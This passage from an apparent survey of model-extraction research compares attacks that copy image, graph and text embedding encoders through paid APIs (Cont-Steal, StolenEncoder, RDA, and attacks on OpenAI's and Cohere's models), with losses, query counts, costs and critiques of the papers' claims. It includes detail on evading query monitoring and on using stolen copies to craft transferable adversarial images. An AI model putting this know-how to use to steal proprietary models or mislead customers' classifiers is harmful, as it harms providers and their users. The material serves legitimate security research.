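The same calculation gives 1.25 for the lamp and 0.80 for the clock, so the batch's average loss is 1.12. If the copy couldn't tell the photos apart, every similarity would be equal and the loss would be log 5, or 1.61.

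In the derivative of the loss, each negative pushes the copy's mug vector away with a strength equal to its share of the denominator. The copy's own lamp vector pushes hardest, at 33%, because the copy currently gives mugs and lamps similar vectors. The target's lamp vector contributes 18%, the copy's clock 12% and the target's clock 10%. The pull towards the target's mug vector has a strength of 73%, the sum of the four pushes. If the update raises the similarity between the two mug vectors from 0.6 to 0.7 and lowers the similarity between the copy's mug and lamp vectors from 0.7 to 0.5, the loss for the mug drops from 1.31 to 1.06. A regression loss would depend only on the distance between the two mug vectors.

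### A good copy need not return the same vectors

Squared error is zero for a perfect copy, but the contrastive loss can still change one. Suppose the target places mugs and lamps fairly close together, at a similarity of 0.6, and the copy reproduces this exactly. The copy's mug vector already points the same way as the target's, so the pull between them is zero, but the negatives still push the mug away from the lamp. Training therefore overshoots, spreading the photos out more evenly than the target does. *Refine, Discriminate and Align* describes this problem for CLIP, whose image vectors are unevenly spread, and gives its own contrastive term a smaller relative weight for CLIP.

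Measurements by Dziedzic and colleagues are consistent with this. They compared copies of a CIFAR10 encoder with an independent encoder, trained the same way as the target but from a different random start. The independent encoder's vectors were an average distance of 34.1 from the target's. A copy trained on 9,000 queries with InfoNCE, the standard contrastive loss, was further away, at 44, while a copy trained with squared error was at 26.6. With 50,000 queries, the distances were 40 for InfoNCE and 14.6 for squared error. Part of the InfoNCE copy's distance may come from differences in vector length, which cosine similarity ignores.

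Yet at 9,000 queries the two losses produced copies with the same accuracy on CIFAR10, 75.5%. The distance between the copy's vectors and the target's hardly matters to an attacker who plans to build new classifiers, since each classifier adapts to the copy's vectors. It would matter to a customer who has already stored a million of the target's vectors in a search index and wants to embed new queries with the copy. If the copy's vectors were far from the target's, searches would return the wrong results unless the customer first fitted a mapping between the two sets.

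### How close Cont-Steal's copies came

The main targets were ResNet-18 encoders pretrained with SimCLR, BYOL, SimSiam and MoCo. MoCo is a contrastive method that keeps a queue of earlier vectors to use as negatives. Against a MoCo target queried with STL10 photos, Cont-Steal reached an agreement of 0.841 and plain regression reached 0.479. The first version of the paper reports 0.852 and 0.590 for this pairing. Cont-Steal's lead is large in both versions, but its size depends on the run or on details that changed between versions.

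As with embeddings and labels, the gain depends on how well the attacker's photos suit the target. Sha and colleagues report that for the SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR10, Cont-Steal beat regression by 0.055 when the attacker had the target's own training images, by 0.207 with STL10 photos and by 0.214 with about 12,000 photos collected from the web. With CIFAR100 photos it reached 0.801, higher than regression reached with the target's own training images. Cont-Steal also needed fewer photos. On an encoder trained on CIFAR100, it reached an agreement of 0.446 with a tenth of the STL10 photos, while regression reached 0.338 with all of them.

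The copy didn't have to share the target's architecture, though sharing it sometimes helped. A ResNet-18 copy of the BYOL target agreed with it on 83.0% of test images, while a larger ResNet-50 copy agreed on 71.4%. For the MoCo target, the difference was negligible.

Sha and colleagues also attacked three larger kinds of encoder: ViT, which cuts an image into patches and processes them with a transformer, the type of network used in language models; MAE, which learns by filling in hidden patches; and CLIP. They conclude that Cont-Steal consistently beats the conventional attack. *Refine, Discriminate and Align* reports a re-run that gives this conclusion some independent support, on tasks with more categories than the usual test sets. The table shows the copy's accuracy as a percentage of the target's.

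| Downstream task | Plain regression | StolenEncoder | Cont-Steal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet (200 kinds of object) | 34.29 | 79.81 | 92.14 |
| CUB-200-2011 (200 species of bird) | 31.35 | 44.58 | 54.88 |
| Food101 (101 dishes) | 28.77 | 40.04 | 79.29 |

Cont-Steal does best on every dataset, but on birds its copy is still little more than half as accurate as the target. Telling 200 species apart requires fine detail, which the copy has few chances to learn from a generic set of surrogate photos.

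### Where the advantage comes from

Unlike plain regression, Cont-Steal augments the photos, compares directions instead of using squared error, and adds negatives. Because it makes all three changes at once, the comparison doesn't show which of them produced its lead of 0.841 to 0.479.

Sha and colleagues removed one group of negatives from the loss, and agreement fell from 0.817 to 0.314. In the text, they identify this group as the copy's own vectors, the second sum in the denominator. In the table, however, they label the missing term with the symbol for the target encoder's vectors, and they give different target encoders in the text and the caption. The more natural reading is that they removed the copy's own vectors, because their explanation in the text is about those.

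But other results don't suggest that the copy's own negatives make a difference on half of all test images. Without those negatives the loss is essentially InfoNCE, and in a comparison on STL10, Sha and colleagues report an agreement of 0.829 for Cont-Steal and 0.806 for InfoNCE, a gap of only 0.023. The ablation in the first version of the paper, on a BYOL target trained on STL10, shows a fall from 0.687 to 0.514 when the attacker queried with STL10 photos. With three other sets of photos, the falls were between 0.02 and 0.06, and accuracy was marginally higher without the extra negatives. In *Refine, Discriminate and Align*, a loss almost identical to Cont-Steal's averaged 72.23% over seven tasks, and InfoNCE averaged 69.43%. The copy's own negatives probably help a little, and the fall to 0.314 is best treated as an outlier.

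Negatives did not help consistently in the same set of tests, where every loss had the same photos, augmentations and target vectors. Plain cosine similarity, which uses no negatives, beat squared error by more than 11 points and did slightly better on average than the loss modelled on Cont-Steal. Negatives helped on traffic signs (65.77% against 55.53% without them) but hurt on CIFAR10 (75.54% against 80.23%). Much of Cont-Steal's lead over conventional regression may therefore come from the augmentation and from dropping squared error, neither of which requires negatives. On text encoders, plain regression does better than the contrastive loss.

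The STL10 comparison also included StolenEncoder, which reached 0.766 to Cont-Steal's 0.829. The comparison is fair only if both attacks used the same number of queries, which Sha and colleagues don't report. StolenEncoder queries the API once per photo, while Cont-Steal's training procedure, as described, queries it again for every photo in every epoch. This can take a hundred times as many queries, which an attacker could have used to run StolenEncoder on many more photos.

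### Comparing losses at equal query counts

In a 2022 paper at ICML, a machine-learning conference, Dziedzic and colleagues made a fairer comparison by fixing the number of queries and varying the loss. Their targets were an ImageNet encoder and smaller encoders they had trained on CIFAR10 and on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers.

They first tried several ways of copying the CIFAR10 encoder, and the vectors that an API sells were evidently enough. Rebuilding the discarded projection head and comparing vectors there mostly made the copy worse, even though contrastive pretraining usually applies its loss after that head. With 9,000 queries, the copy made through a rebuilt head scored 59.9% on CIFAR10, while the best copy made directly from the returned vectors scored 76.9%. An attacker with access to the real head's outputs reached only 75.6%, but did slightly better than the direct attacker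 on house numbers.

The choice of loss mattered more. The four main candidates were squared error, InfoNCE, soft nearest neighbour and Wasserstein. Like InfoNCE, the soft nearest neighbour loss contrasts matching with non-matching pairs, but it usually scores closeness by Euclidean distance. Wasserstein distance measures how much work it takes to rearrange one set of numbers into another. All the copies in this table come from 9,000 queries to the CIFAR10 encoder, without augmentation.

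| Loss | CIFAR10 | STL10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target encoder | 79.0% | 67.9% | 65.1% |
| Squared error | 75.5% | 64.8% | 58.8% |
| InfoNCE | 75.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| Soft nearest neighbour | 76.9% | 67.1% | 67.3% |
| Wasserstein | 63.9% | 50.8% | 49.5% |

Wasserstein is clearly a poor choice, but the other three are close together except on house numbers. The order also changes with the target. When Dziedzic and colleagues attacked the encoder trained on house numbers, InfoNCE was the best of these four on all three tasks, and soft nearest neighbour did worse than squared error.

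The order also depends on how many queries the attacker can make. Another experiment used only house-number photos to attack the CIFAR10 encoder, then tested the copies on CIFAR10.

| Queries | Squared error | InfoNCE | Soft nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 36.1% | 35.7% | 39.3% |
| 1,000 | 43.4% | 38.6% | 40.0% |
| 5,000 | 55.6% | 50.5% | 55.5% |
| 10,000 | 59.3% | 59.3% | 60.4% |
| 20,000 | 58.1% | 69.3% | 67.2% |
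| 50,000 | 61.6% | 71.8% | 70.9% |

Squared error matches or beats InfoNCE up to about 10,000 queries, then almost stops improving. InfoNCE starts slowly but keeps gaining, and it leads by ten points at 50,000 queries. Dziedzic and colleagues also conclude from their experiments as a whole that squared error tends to work better with fewer queries and InfoNCE with more. So an attacker shouldn't assume that a contrastive loss is better when queries are scarce, which is when the choice of loss matters most.

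In the last row, the attacker sent only pictures of digits, yet the copy classified animals and vehicles with 71.8% accuracy, against 79.0% for the target. A provider watching for queries that resemble its own training data would have seen nothing suspicious.

### An ImageNet encoder for a fifth of the images

The most quoted claim in this work is that an attacker can steal an encoder with less than a fifth of the queries needed to train it. Here, "queries needed to train it" means the number of images the owner trained on. For the ImageNet encoder, a public ResNet-50, the owner used about 1.2 million images and the attacker sent 200,000, or one sixth as many. At the $3.20 per 1,000 queries that Liu and colleagues paid Clarifai, that would cost $640.

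| Downstream task | Target | InfoNCE, 50,000 queries | InfoNCE, 200,000 queries | InfoNCE, 250,000 queries | Squared error, 200,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.9% | 88.5% | 90.5% | 90.2% | 87.6% |
| STL10 | 94.9% | 64.9% | 81.2% | 85.8% | 47.8% |
| CIFAR10 | 90.3% | 65.2% | 79.0% | 80.0% | 56.1% |
| CIFAR100 | 71.5% | 35.1% | 53.4% | 57.0% | 22.6% |
| SVHN | 79.4% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 71.5% | 55.4% |

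Dziedzic and colleagues support the claim with the copy's 90.5% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, which is within 1.5 points of the target. That is the least informative number in the table, because a classifier can do almost as well on Fashion-MNIST without an encoder. On CIFAR100, the copy made with 200,000 queries is 18 points below the target. This copy is useful, but calling the original stolen overstates how much of its ability the attacker has obtained.

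On house numbers, the InfoNCE copy's accuracy falls from 62.1% with 50,000 queries to 48.3% with 200,000, then rises to 71.5% with 250,000. More queries should not make a copy that much worse, so accuracy must vary considerably between training runs, or with how well the settings happened to suit each run, which is a reason not to read too much into any single entry.

The attack on this encoder largely failed with squared error. At 200,000 queries the copy scored 22.6% on CIFAR100 and less than half on STL10, even though squared error had worked well on the small CIFAR10 encoder. The copies were trained on images very similar to the target's own training set, which favours the attacker. The experiment also doesn't include an encoder pretrained on the same 200,000 photos without the API, which would show how much of the accuracy came from the photos alone.

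### A close copy as a place to prepare other attacks

Agreement matters most to an attacker who uses the copy to prepare an attack on the original, which Jagielski and colleagues call reconnaissance.

The usual example is an adversarial input, an image changed slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that a classifier gives the wrong answer. Finding such changes is much easier with a model's weights, because the attacker can calculate how each pixel affects the output. An embedding API doesn't reveal the weights, so the attacker would have to search by trial and error, paying for each attempt and leaving a record with the provider. With a stolen encoder, they can do the calculation on their own computer as often as they like, and they need the API only to check whether the result works there too.

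Sha and colleagues found that images crafted to fool a classifier built on the stolen encoder often also fooled the one built on the target. Two equally accurate encoders can rely on different features, so a change that misleads one may not affect the other. A copy trained to reproduce the target's vectors is more likely to rely on the same features as the target and make the same mistakes.

Such an attack mostly threatens the provider's customers. Many of them may have built classifiers on the same encoder, for instance to keep banned goods off a marketplace, and an image that the encoder embeds in the wrong place could mislead several of those classifiers at once. The attacker wouldn't have the customers' exact classifiers, but could train a similar one on the copy with public labelled data.

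Sha et al. and Dziedzic et al. also mention using a stolen model to extract private information about the original's training data. It is less clear how much a copy helps with that. Dziedzic et al. looked for traces of the private training set, hoping to use them as proof of theft, and found a much weaker signal in encoders than in ordinary classifiers.

Agreement on ordinary test photos only imperfectly predicts how well an adversarial image will transfer, because the attacker has moved that image away from anything in the test set. Two encoders that agree on 84% of normal photos could agree on far fewer altered ones. An attacker would do better to test the altered images directly, which takes a handful of queries.

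## RDA: averaged embeddings and a like-for-like count of queries

With StolenEncoder, the attacker requests one vector per image, and with Cont-Steal, a new one in every epoch. RDA, short for "refine, discriminate and align", is a compromise in which the attacker requests ten vectors per image before training starts, averages them, and trains the copy on the average. Wu and colleagues posted the attack in 2023 and presented it in 2024 at ECCV, a computer-vision conference.

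### Why average ten embeddings

StolenEncoder assumes that the target returns similar vectors for a photo and its altered versions. Wu and colleagues argue that this is only modestly true for images unlike the target's pretraining data. They made 500 altered versions of each of five images, ran them through an encoder pretrained on CIFAR10, and plotted the vectors in two dimensions. Some vectors were far from the rest of their group and close to those of a different image. An attacker who stores a single vector per image may be storing one of these outliers.

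RDA replaces the single vector with a sample-wise prototype. The attacker crops and alters image *x*ᵢ in *n* = 10 ways, sends all ten versions to the API, and stores the mean of the returned vectors:

$$p_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c=1}^{n} f_t(A_c(x_i))$$

Take the shop's mug photo again, with invented vectors and *n* = 4. The target returns (0.60, 0.80) for the original and (0.62, 0.78), (0.50, 0.86), (0.40, 0.92) and (0.48, 0.88) for four altered versions, so the prototype is (0.50, 0.86). The average squared distance from the four altered vectors is 0.0224 to the original's vector and 0.0088 to the prototype. The difference, 0.0136, is the squared distance between the original's vector and the prototype. The same relation holds for any vector *q* and any set of altered vectors *v*₁ to *v*ₙ with mean *p*:

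$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{c}\|v_c-q\|^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{c}\|v_c-p\|^2+\|p-q\|^2$$

No single vector can be closer, on average, to the vectors of an image's altered copies than their mean is. This weakens one of the paper's demonstrations. Wu and colleagues made 50 altered crops of an image and found that the prototype was more similar to the crops' vectors than the original image's vector was. But they had computed the prototype by averaging those same 50 vectors, so this result was almost guaranteed. Testing the prototype on 50 new crops would have been fairer.

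The relation also explains how ten queries can replace a hundred. Let *q* be the copy's output. An attacker who trains with squared error and queries for a fresh *v*_c in each epoch minimises the left side over many epochs. The first term on the right doesn't depend on the copy, so training on the stored mean pushes the copy in the same direction without further queries. Ten crops only estimate the mean over all possible alterations, but the expected squared error of that estimate is a tenth of the error from one crop. In tests with 1 to 100 crops per image, Wu and colleagues saw no further improvement after ten. The equivalence is exact only for squared error, which is one part of RDA's loss.

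The prototype is a better target than StolenEncoder's single vector, but it is still one target for every altered version of an image.

### A loss that separates and aligns

The discriminating part of the loss, L_D, separates the embeddings of different images. It resembles Cont-Steal's contrastive loss but uses the stored prototype instead of a fresh target vector. In each step, the attacker runs five altered versions of each image in the batch, rather than one, through the copy.

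The aligning part, L_A, considers only matching pairs, and compares them in both length and angle:

$$\mathcal{L}_A=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log \mathrm{MSE}_i-\log \mathrm{sim}_i\right)$$

Here MSEᵢ is the average squared distance between the copy's five vectors and the prototype, and simᵢ is their average cosine similarity, rescaled to between 0 and 1. Because of the logarithm, a given reduction in distance lowers the loss more when the copy is closer to the prototype. Reducing MSE from 0.9 to 0.8 lowers the loss by 0.12, while reducing it from 0.4 to 0.3 lowers it by 0.29. The logarithm has the opposite effect for similarity, where an increase from 0.3 to 0.4 lowers the loss more than an increase from 0.8 to 0.9. The full loss is λ₁L_D + λ₂L_A, with both weights normally set to 1.

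Despite its complexity, the full loss averaged only slightly higher than plain cosine similarity in the seven-task comparison of losses, at 73.28% against 72.54%. It did much better on traffic signs, with 62.75% against 55.53%, but about two points worse on house numbers.

Wu and colleagues suggest that the aligning part fits the copy closely to the Tiny ImageNet surrogate images, and that this helps on house numbers because they resemble those images. Another of their experiments makes this hard to believe. With 2,500 house-number images as the surrogate dataset, the copy scored 68.78% on house numbers, against 73.74% with Tiny ImageNet. Traffic signs showed the same pattern, with 54.84% from traffic-sign images and 62.75% from Tiny ImageNet. With only 2,500 images, an attacker who wants to classify traffic signs seems better off sending varied photos than traffic signs.

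### Counting the queries

*N* is the number of surrogate images and *L* is the number of training epochs. The last two columns use *N* = 2,500, *L* = 100, *n* = 10 and Clarifai's 2022 price of $3.20 per 1,000 queries.

| Attack | Queries | Example | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain regression | N | 2,500 | $8 |
| StolenEncoder | N | 2,500 | $8 |
| RDA | n × N | 25,000 | $80 |
| Cont-Steal | N × L | 250,000 | $800 |

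RDA's saving over Cont-Steal is a fixed factor of *L*/*n*, or ten in this example, though Wu and colleagues describe it as exponential. The prices are hypothetical. To avoid breaking the law, the researchers attacked only encoders they ran themselves, not commercial APIs.

### Cont-Steal's $12 bill

By this count, Cont-Steal uses by far the most queries. Yet Sha and colleagues estimate that using it to steal a SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR10 costs $11.83 ($1.83 plus $10), compared with $58.68 to pretrain the encoder from scratch. They assume $1 per 1,000 queries, based on Amazon's prices, and $2.934 per hour for an A100 GPU.

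They describe the two parts as query cost and training cost, in that order, but the figures only fit the reverse order. Training took 0.62 hours, which comes to $1.82 at $2.934 an hour, so the $1.83 must be for GPU time. The smaller figures for the other three encoders match their GPU times equally well. The remaining $10, which is the same for all four, would then pay for 10,000 queries.

The published algorithm needs many more than 10,000 queries, unless the surrogate dataset was tiny. It queries every image again in each epoch, so 10,000 queries would cover only 100 images over 100 epochs. In a separate experiment, Sha and colleagues still got an agreement of 0.562 after ten epochs on a tenth of their surrogate images, which would be implausible if that tenth were only ten images.

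The GPU time also suggests that the attack used more than 10,000 queries. When Wu and colleagues re-ran Cont-Steal with 2,500 images for 100 epochs, training passed 250,000 altered images through the copy in 4.08 minutes. At that speed, the attack's 0.62 hours would be enough for about 2.3 million. If the attack had used only 10,000 queries in total, the A100 would have processed fewer than five small images per second. The two teams may have used different hardware and image sizes, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 200 times.

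The most likely explanation is that Sha and colleagues used about 10,000 images and charged for each one once. They don't report the number of queries, so only the training code could settle whether the experiments followed the published algorithm or reused stored vectors. If they followed it for 100 epochs, the attack took a million queries and the bill should have been

$$1{,}000{,}000\times\frac{\$1}{1{,}000}+\$1.83=\$1{,}001.83$$

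This is about 17 times the cost of pretraining the same encoder. The bill also excludes time spent waiting for the API, on the grounds that it is normally shorter than the training time. At an assumed ten answers per second, a million queries would take nearly 28 hours, compared with 20 hours for pretraining. An attacker who stored one vector per image would pay about $12, but that would be a different attack, and Cont-Steal's published accuracies might not apply to it.

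Neither total helps much in judging whether theft is worthwhile, because an attacker could make the small CIFAR10 encoder for $59 instead of stealing it. An extra thousand dollars would matter much less to someone copying the largest CLIP ResNet, which took 255,744 GPU-hours to train.

### Results at one and ten percent of the queries

In the main comparison in *Refine, Discriminate and Align*, every attack uses the same 2,500 images to copy the same CIFAR10 encoder. The table shows each copy's accuracy as a percentage of the target's.

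| Downstream task | Cont-Steal, 250,000 queries | RDA, 2,500 queries | RDA, 25,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 80.43 | 83.84 | 85.85 |
| CIFAR100 | 73.94 | 77.49 | 83.08 |
| STL10 | 80.08 | 82.25 | 85.56 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 95.55 | 94.27 | 101.60 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 96.39 | 96.79 | 99.95 |
| MNIST (digits) | 98.03 | 98.97 | 99.33 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 95.39 | 94.69 | 100.84 |
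| Average | 88.54 | 89.76 | 93.74 |

RDA's accuracy ratio is 1.22 points higher than Cont-Steal's with 1% of the queries and 5.20 points higher with 10%. The smaller lead may be partly noise, since Wu and colleagues report CIFAR10 accuracies of 78.50% and 79.39% in two experiments whose settings appear identical. The evidence that RDA saves queries is much stronger than the evidence for its lead, because the copy made with 2,500 queries performs about as well as Cont-Steal's or better on every task.

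However, averaging played no part in that copy. Wu and colleagues sent each original image to the encoder only once and stored its vector, as StolenEncoder does. Any advantage over StolenEncoder must therefore come from the loss and from training on five altered versions of each image. With the same number of queries, StolenEncoder's average ratio was 82.07%, and traffic signs alone account for more than half of RDA's lead.

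Another experiment fixed the budget at 2,500 queries and varied how the attacker spent it.

| Images | Crops per image | Accuracy on CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 65.38% |
| 625 | 4 | 67.07% |
| 1,250 | 2 | 71.44% |
| 2,500 | 1 | 76.36% |

Querying another crop of an old image improved accuracy much less than querying a new image. Averaging ten crops of each of the 2,500 images raised the total to 25,000 queries but increased accuracy only from 76.36% to 78.50%. The paper doesn't report RDA with 25,000 different images and one query each, but given this pattern, that would probably do better. Prototypes are therefore most useful to an attacker who has run out of suitable images, perhaps because the target specialises in medical scans, while one who can download more photos would probably do better to start with that.

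Averaging the ratios can also hide failures. When the target was a MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones, RDA's copy reached only 70.84% of the target's accuracy on traffic signs. On house numbers, the copy scored 58.54% and the target 27.54%, a ratio of 212.56%, which raised the average over the four tasks tested to 124%.

### CLIP was harder to copy

Wu and colleagues also attacked the ImageNet encoder with 40,000 surrogate images and CLIP with 60,000. The copy of the ImageNet encoder reached between 94% and 99% of its target's accuracy on four tasks, and the copy of CLIP reached between 81% and 97%.

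The RDA paper emphasises that its 60,000 images are only 0.015% of the number of image-text pairs behind CLIP. But with ten crops per image the attack takes 600,000 queries, which would cost $1,920 at Clarifai's rate. StolenEncoder needed only $361.60 worth of queries for a copy that kept 93% to 101% of CLIP's accuracy. RDA's advantage on a small CIFAR10 encoder therefore may not carry over to a large one. However, the two papers used different surrogate images and trained their copies and classifiers differently, so this comparison doesn't prove that StolenEncoder is the better attack on CLIP.

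For CLIP, Wu and colleagues also changed the balance between the two parts of the loss, giving L_A a weight of 20 because L_D would have spread CLIP's vectors out too evenly.

### What the query count leaves out

Wu and colleagues embedded 2,000 images from CIFAR10's test set to see how unevenly CLIP's vectors were spread. An attacker would also have to buy these vectors. They cost only $6.40, but the query formula omits them because it covers just the vectors used in the final training run.

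Failed runs and tuning can cost far more, depending on the attack. An attacker who has stored the prototypes can train twenty copies with different settings and pay for the vectors only once. With Cont-Steal as published, the attacker has to buy a new set for each run. Sha and colleagues tried nine combinations of learning rate and batch size, and agreement ranged from 0.775 to 0.827. Repeating that search with 2,500 images and 100 epochs would take 2.25 million queries, or $7,200 at Clarifai's rate. An attacker could reduce this by saving every altered image with its vector and reusing the pairs in later runs.

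Training time is a smaller expense. For the CIFAR10 encoder, RDA took 10.65 minutes to train, compared with 5.53 for StolenEncoder and 4.08 for Cont-Steal, because the copy processes five versions of each image. At the A100 price that Sha and colleagues used, the extra minutes cost about 30 cents. Wu and colleagues also let the other attacks train for 300 epochs to make up for the difference, and RDA still performed better.

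They also spent 13.18 minutes per run choosing which version of the copy to keep. After each epoch they measured the copy's accuracy on CIFAR10 with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar labelled images, and they kept the version with the highest accuracy. This requires labelled photos, but under the usual threat model the attacker has only unlabelled ones. For the CIFAR10 encoder, the labelled photos also came from the same source as the target's pretraining data. Every attack in the comparison used this method, so it doesn't favour RDA, but all the copies may look slightly better than a real attacker's would.

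### Smaller budgets, on graphs

Xu, Qian and colleagues (2025) later copied an encoder with far fewer queries, between 100 and 1,000, in *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models*. Their target, GraphCLIP, embeds items linked in a graph, such as papers linked by citations. Its developers trained it to place each item near a text encoder's vector for a description of that item, so a user can classify a paper by comparing its vector with the vectors for the category names. As with CLIP's captions, this kind of classification is a stricter test of a copy than training a new classifier.

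The attack is plain regression with squared error on vectors scaled to length one. In the most successful version, the attacker queried randomly chosen parts of a large citation graph of computer-science papers and trained a copy with 2.9 million parameters, compared with the target's 128 million. The table shows averages over three graphs that the attacker had not queried.

| Queries | Accuracy | Agreement |
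|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 67.26% | 82.89% |
| 500 | 67.18% | 81.83% |
| 250 | 65.92% | 78.56% |
| 100 | 62.84% | 73.16% |
| Target encoder | 67.96% | – |

With 1,000 queries, the copy was almost as accurate as the target but gave a different answer for about one item in six. When Xu and colleagues queried all their academic graphs, about 235,000 items in total, agreement with the target on the same three test graphs was still only about 86%.

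The source of the queries mattered more than their number. A copy of the same design trained on 1,000 queries from PubMed, a graph of medical papers, reached 64.26% agreement, while one trained on 100 computer-science queries reached 73.16%. The target's pretraining data included PubMed, so access to that data is not necessarily an advantage.

A short argument in the paper helps explain this. Suppose the copy's vector is within ε of the target's for every queried item, and every test item is within ε of some queried item under both encoders. For any test item, the copy's vector is then within ε of its vector for the queried neighbour, which is within ε of the target's vector for that neighbour, which is within ε of the target's vector for the test item. The copy's error on the test item is therefore at most 3ε. Label vectors of length one are at most 2 apart, so the copy can choose a different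 label only where the target's scores for the two labels differ by at most 6ε. If the queries are all medical papers, a computer science paper may have no close neighbour among them, and the argument then does not apply, however many medical papers the attacker sends.

These budgets don't transfer directly to images. Each item already comes with a vector that a pretrained language model computed from its text, so the copy starts with input that is much more processed than the pixels an image encoder gets. A useful baseline would compare those text vectors directly with the category names, without querying the target. The best results also come from trying several query sources and network designs, and an attacker might not know in advance which to choose.

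Xu and colleagues also say they copied GraphCLIP with 0.07% of its training time and an average accuracy loss of 0.15 percentage points. Both figures come from the attack with unlimited queries, so they don't show what an attacker can do with few queries. An attacker might do better with 100 to 1,000 queries than the results show, because the queries in those tests were picked at random. Xu and colleagues suggest choosing each new query according to where the copy still disagrees with the target, but leave that attack to future work.

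## Copying OpenAI's and Cohere's text embedding models

Tamber and colleagues attacked two commercial models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and Cohere's embed-english-v3.0. They collected about nine million embeddings from each and trained copies for under $300 apiece. They posted the work in 2024 and published it in April 2025 in the Findings of NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. Both targets were flagship models at the time, and OpenAI still describes text-embedding-3-large as its most capable embedding model.

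An earlier paper, *Sentence Embedding Encoders are Easy to Steal but Hard to Defend* (Dziedzic, Boenisch and colleagues, 2023), reports copying sentence encoders with as few as one query for every 40 of the target's training examples. The researchers made the targets themselves by fine-tuning TinyBERT, BERT base or RoBERTa large to judge whether one sentence follows from another. An attacker could download the same three starting networks for free, so only the fine-tuning was private.

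Tamber and colleagues were referring to this work when they objected that earlier attackers knew the target's architecture and training data. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) describes the attacker in this work as knowing less than that. The attacker may learn the architecture family from the API, and trains on sentences from any open source. Tamber and colleagues also object that SentEval, the set of tests used to score the copies, is older than BERT and fairly easy. They wanted to know whether an attacker could copy a model built for search without being told what it was.

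### Search by embedding, and how to score it

Dense retrieval is search by comparing embeddings. A search system embeds every document once and stores the vectors. It then embeds each query and returns the documents whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the query's vector.

Suppose the second-hand shop puts its stock online, and a customer searches for "lamp for reading". Using made-up two-entry vectors, suppose the embedding model turns the query into (0.8, 0.6), a desk lamp listing into (0.6, 0.8), and a mug listing into (−0.6, 0.8). The query's similarity is 0.96 to the lamp and 0 to the mug, so the lamp comes first.

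The usual score for a ranked list is nDCG@10, which stands for normalised discounted cumulative gain over the top ten results. Human judges first grade how relevant each document is to the query. A document at rank *i* then earns its grade divided by log₂(*i* + 1), so relevant documents count for less the lower they appear. The total is divided by the total for the best possible order:

$$\mathrm{nDCG@10} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{10} \mathrm{rel}_i/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{10} \mathrm{rel}^{*}_i/\log_2(i+1)}$$

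Here relᵢ is the grade of the document at rank *i*, and rel*ᵢ is the grade at that rank in the best order. If the shop has two suitable lamps, each with grade 1, and the search puts them at ranks 1 and 3, the total is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The best order would give 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, so nDCG@10 is 0.92. If the second lamp falls to rank 11, it adds nothing to the total and the score drops to 0.61. Papers usually multiply these scores by 100.

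### The attack and its bill

The surrogate dataset was MS MARCO, which Microsoft built from Bing searches. It contains 8.8 million short passages from web pages and 809,000 queries. Tamber and colleagues removed passages that only repeated the beginning or end of another, which left about 8.4 million. They held back 400,000 passages and 100,000 queries for choosing the best version of each copy, and trained on the remaining 8.7 million passages and queries. MS MARCO also includes labels showing which passages answer which queries, but the attack doesn't use them.

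The copies started as BERT base, with 110 million parameters, or BERT large, with 340 million. To embed a text, the copy averages BERT's last hidden states over all the tokens, which gives 768 numbers for BERT base and 1,024 for BERT large. A trainable linear layer then converts the average to the size of the target's embeddings. Users of Cohere's API specify whether a text is a query or a document, presumably because the model treats the two differently, so the researchers put "Query: " or "Document: " in front of every text they gave to the copy.

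Training raises the average cosine similarity between the target's vectors and the copy's, without augmentation or negative examples. Training made 40 passes through the 8.7 million texts for BERT large and 50 for BERT base, on a single GPU that rented for $0.74 an hour.

| Cost | Copy of OpenAI's model | Copy of Cohere's model |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | $88 | $68 |
| Training BERT large, 268 hours | $198 | $198 |
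| **Total with BERT large** | **$286** | **$266** |
| Total with BERT base, 104 hours ($77) | $165 | $145 |

At $0.13 per million tokens, $88 buys about 677 million tokens, or an average of 74 for each of the 9.2 million texts. Both companies charge by the token, so short passages helped keep the bill low.

For the BERT large copies, computing cost more than twice as much as the embeddings. These costs are for one successful training run. Tamber and colleagues found that higher learning rates made training unstable, so an attacker repeating the work would probably also have to pay for GPU time on some failed runs.

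### Results on familiar and unfamiliar text

The TREC Deep Learning (TREC-DL) tests use new questions to search the MS MARCO passages for answers. BEIR is a benchmark of other collections, and the 17 used here include medical papers, financial questions, news articles and claims to check against Wikipedia. The table gives nDCG@10 for the BERT large copies. In the last two rows, the copy encodes only one side of the search, either the queries or the documents, and the provider's model still encodes the other.

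| Setting | Cohere, TREC-DL | Cohere, BEIR | OpenAI, TREC-DL | OpenAI, BEIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's model encodes everything | 71.1 | 52.8 | 71.7 | 52.5 |
| Copy encodes everything | 71.8 | 47.1 | 68.8 | 46.7 |
| Copy encodes only queries | 71.2 | 51.9 | 69.1 | 47.4 |
| Copy encodes only passages | 71.6 | 47.3 | 69.9 | 49.7 |

On TREC-DL, the copy of Cohere's model scored 0.7 points higher than the original, and the copy of OpenAI's kept 96% of the original's score. These scores overstate the copies' quality because, although the queries were new, each copy had trained on the original's vectors for more than 90% of the passages it had to search. TREC-DL also has only about a hundred queries with judged answers, so the small lead over Cohere's model could easily be chance.

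The results on BEIR are much better evidence of what an attacker gets. Both copies scored nearly six points below the originals, a loss of about 11%, and the losses varied widely between collections. On news articles (Robust04), the Cohere copy scored 53.9 against the original's 54.1. On the Wikipedia claims (FEVER), it scored 70.7 against 89.0. The OpenAI copy lost almost 15 points on financial questions, scoring 40.0 against 54.7, but less than a point at finding duplicate questions from Quora. Tamber and colleagues expected some loss because earlier search models trained on MS MARCO had done well on its passages but worse on BEIR than BM25, an old keyword-matching method.

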